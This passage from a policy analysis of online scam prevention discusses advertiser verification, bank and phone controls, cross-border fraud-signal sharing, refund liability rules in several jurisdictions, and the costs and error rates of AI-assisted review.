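Some measures, such as verifying every advertiser, protect a niche even if nobody has noticed it. Verifying every advertiser would also close the gap that let ads blocked in Taiwan run elsewhere. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them.

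According to Carrier Management, Meta's internal documents put the cost of verifying every advertiser at roughly $2 billion. Staff thought blocking unverified advertisers could also cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Some of that revenue would have come from scammers, so not all of it would be a loss to society. Another internal analysis estimated that laws making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Regulators can therefore make verification the cheaper choice by imposing such liability.

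A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Meta's spokesman said Meta turned the company down because the verification process took too long, regardless of price. A $20 fee is trivial for a business that spends $10,000 on ads, but a baker in Maribor might spend only $15 on an ad for Easter cakes and would probably stop advertising if Meta passed the fee on. Some honest sellers, such as recent migrants without local documents or traders who have never registered a business, couldn't pass the check even if it were free.

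Meta has so far preferred partial verification. In Thailand, it requires verification only from advertisers who reach Thai users and meet its risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). These advertisers must verify who pays for and benefits from their ads, and users can see the names. This spares most small sellers, but it works only if Meta can recognise risky advertisers when their ads are in Thai.

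New advertiser accounts seem a natural place to start. A 2022 analysis by Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta says it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. A platform could let new advertisers spend small sums before it asks for verification documents, but scammers could then avoid the check by opening many accounts and spending little on each.

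Scammers can also get past identity checks with forged documents or bought accounts, but this costs money. Suppose a check raises the price of a usable account from $70 to $200, and the account lasts for 100 AI conversations. Each conversation costs about $2, so a $70 delivery scam breaks even only if one target in 35 pays, the same rate as when a person had to type the replies. A marketplace could apply such a check to sellers as well as advertisers, since scams that start from a listing, such as one for a free sofa, involve no ad.

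Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* says that financial advertisers must also be authorised by national regulators, and that this scheme has helped Google block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide. The scheme suits small countries. A Slovene regulator, for example, already has a list of authorised firms, and Google can use it without understanding the ad very well, as long as it recognises that the ad is financial.

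### Phone numbers and bank accounts

Controls on phone numbers, web domains and bank accounts work whatever the language or wording of a scam, because they don't require anyone to read the messages. Singapore, for example, has required organisations to register the sender names that appear on their text messages since January 2023. Cases of scam texts fell by 70% in the three months after the registry's launch, according to the country's telecoms regulator (IMDA, 2023). But three months is a short period, and scammers may have switched to messaging apps.

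Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account before a euro transfer goes out. The Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in the first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The check makes it harder to pose as a known company, but it does much less against the sofa scam, because the scammer can give the buyer the name of the money mule who owns the account and say it is the courier's.

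The receiving account is probably the best place to look for scams with scattered victims. If 100 people in 20 countries each lose $70 to one account, the bank that holds the account can see all 100 payments even if hardly anyone complains. It might notice many small transfers from strangers abroad, followed by quick withdrawals. An honest seller of crochet patterns could have similar payments, though, and having a bank account closed is much worse than having a listing removed. The bank should ask the customer about the payments before it closes the account.

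### Sharing signals across companies and borders

The bank can't see the listings, and the platform may not see the payments. The Global Signal Exchange is one attempt to connect such clues. Google co-founded it, and the British non-profit Oxford Information Labs runs it. Members share "signals", such as email and web addresses they have linked to fraud. The exchange launched in 2025 and now holds 1.2 billion signals, according to SecurityBrief US.

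In one case published by the exchange, the UK's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google's staff used to find a cluster of linked Gmail accounts. The tip helped to disrupt almost 50,000 fraudulent accounts and over 5,000 fake sites, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool*. Mobile Europe's *UK’s Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers’ backing* reports that the case also led to a large criminal referral in West Africa.

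That is about 550 accounts per signal, but the exchange chose which case to publish. The count doesn't measure how much money the sharing saved victims, or how many of the other signals led to anything. The case still shows why sharing could help small markets. An address that one victim reports in Slovenia can lead to accounts used to cheat people in thirty countries, as long as the scammer reuses something and somebody makes the first report.

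Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 37 platforms for joint analysis of fraud data and found that most focused on their home markets, although 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered cross-border sharing essential. In 2026 Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised in an accord to share threat intelligence. In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission also suggested exchanging signals with trusted outsiders such as banks.

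A shared list also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a phone number, the person who uses it could lose access to a bank, a marketplace and an email account in the same week, without learning which company was responsible. Entries can also become outdated, because phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. Each entry therefore needs an expiry date, a record of who added it and a way to challenge it. Members can limit the harm to privacy by sharing account details and coded fingerprints instead of customers' messages, and by treating a match as a reason to investigate further.

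### Who pays when a scam succeeds

Companies check too little partly because the losses fall on somebody else, and liability rules try to fix that. The best evidence comes from Britain, where payment firms have had to refund most customers tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half.

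Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim makes the payment. It found that monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and paperwork. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) figures show that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money in claims that the rules covered.

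The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it worked comes from the firms that received the scam money. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much of it, relative to their total payments, as the best. The five worst firms then cut this rate by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by 23% at most. Extreme figures tend to move back towards the average anyway, but such large falls suggest that the worst firms had been neglecting a problem they could reduce. Fraudsters had in effect found payment firms where scams got little attention, and the rule reduced that gap without anyone having to identify the victims' languages or towns.

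Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after being fairly stable since 2020. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since spring 2023, well before the rule. If the whole international increase were displacement, it would cancel just over half of the £73 million fall. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts scams by when they happened and the other by when banks recorded them. Frontier Economics thinks some displacement is likely but couldn't estimate how much.

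The rule is also weakest for small frauds. The number of scam payments fell at first, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value purchase and advance-fee scams. Firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so a victim who loses a $70 delivery fee could get nothing, and the firm would have little financial reason to stop the next such scam. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the regulator plans a formal consultation on changes in December 2026.

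The European Union is close to adopting a narrower rule. Parliament's economic committee approved the Payment Services Regulation on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that governments had already backed it by 27 votes to 0. The main provisions apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so not before autumn 2028.

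Under the new rule, banks must refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The rule does not cover scammers who pose as couriers, relatives or investment advisers, so it excludes the free sofa scam and most other frauds in low-attention niches. Victims must also report the fraud to the police. Only 6% of Romanian victims in the EU survey had done so, although the prospect of a refund would probably persuade more to report.

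Platforms will have to repay banks in some cases, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. PYMNTS reports that a platform becomes liable when it hosts fraudulent financial content and fails to remove it after notice. If nobody reports a scam, the platform receives no notice and owes nothing. A separate provision avoids this weakness by allowing large platforms and search engines to carry financial services ads only from firms authorised in the customer's country, as Finextra reports.

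EU law already treats similar victims very differently. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. The fraudster used her login details to take about €700. On 15 October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026)). The bank can try to recover the money later. If the fraudster had persuaded the woman to send the money herself, this right to an immediate refund wouldn't have applied. Other things being equal, scammers therefore do better when victims make the payment themselves.

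The table compares how four sets of rules would treat a victim who pays for delivery of a sofa that doesn't exist.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Who may have to pay | Would the victim get the delivery fee back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force since October 2024 | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Perhaps not, because firms can deduct up to £100 |
| European Union | Awaiting a final vote | The bank, and sometimes a platform that ignored a notice | No, because the scammer didn't pose as the bank |
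| Australia | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms | Probably, if the draft refund rule survives |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Banks first, then telecoms companies | No, because the scheme covers only phishing |

Australia's framework is the broadest of these. One disputes body will handle complaints against banks, telecoms companies and platforms, according to the financial regulator ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach. Draft rules from May 2026 would refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation, writes the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). This would help with small losses, which can cost more to investigate than they are worth. It would also attract false claims, as refund-only policies did for Chinese merchants, so verifying losses matters a great deal.

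Singapore handles banks and platforms separately. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and covers phishing, according to the law firm Reed Smith. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* describes a "waterfall" in which banks have primary responsibility and telecoms companies have secondary responsibility. For platforms, the government has issued four directives to Meta, Apple and Google since September 2025, mostly about impersonation of officials and agencies (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). In August 2026 it proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for each failure to comply, according to Marketing-Interactive.

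Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026, and losses by 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The police credit the directives, along with restrictions on suspects' access to services and faster disruption of scams. Those measures overlapped, so no one can tell from the totals which of them worked. Singapore is also closely watched, so the results may not apply to places that get less attention.

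### Does AI review offset cheap generation?

When AI makes review cheaper, missing a shift in fraud costs less. Suppose AI lets each reviewer in the 100-hour example do ten times as much. If the platform doesn't notice that fraud has shifted from $900,000 in one market and $100,000 in the other to $500,000 in each, it loses about $16,000 a month more than it would with the best split of hours, down from $111,000. When review is cheap enough, the platform can watch every market closely and doesn't have to guess where fraud will go next.

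That assumes AI review works equally well everywhere. If it can recognise only 40% of the scams in the niche, at least $300,000 of the $500,000 gets through, however many hours the software runs. To measure and improve that detection rate, people have to collect local examples, buy from local sellers and check the results.

More review also leads to more wrongful removals. Suppose a platform has a million listings in a small language, of which 1,000 are scams. Software that catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest listings would flag 800 scams and 9,990 honest listings. If the platform removed everything flagged, it would take down about 12 honest listings for each scam. The risk is real, since Meta later reversed about a quarter of its software's actions on Facebook posts in Maltese.

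A person who reads the language could check all 10,790 flagged listings at 35 seconds each in about 105 hours, compared with about 9,700 hours for the full million. AI therefore saves nearly all of the reading, but the platform still needs that person, who could also hear appeals. Appeals matter more in a small market because a seller may have no other platform with enough buyers.

Platforms can also warn users, which is milder than removing a listing. Meta has been expanding a Messenger system that warns users when a new contact's messages resemble a common scam, then offers an AI review if the user shares the recent chat, according to PPC Land (2026). A warning suits the sofa scam because the listing looks honest and the seller becomes suspicious only when asking for delivery money in advance. If the warning is wrong, the honest seller has to answer a question or two but keeps the listing.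 The buyer chooses whether to share the chat for AI review, but the automatic scan that comes first still raises a privacy concern.
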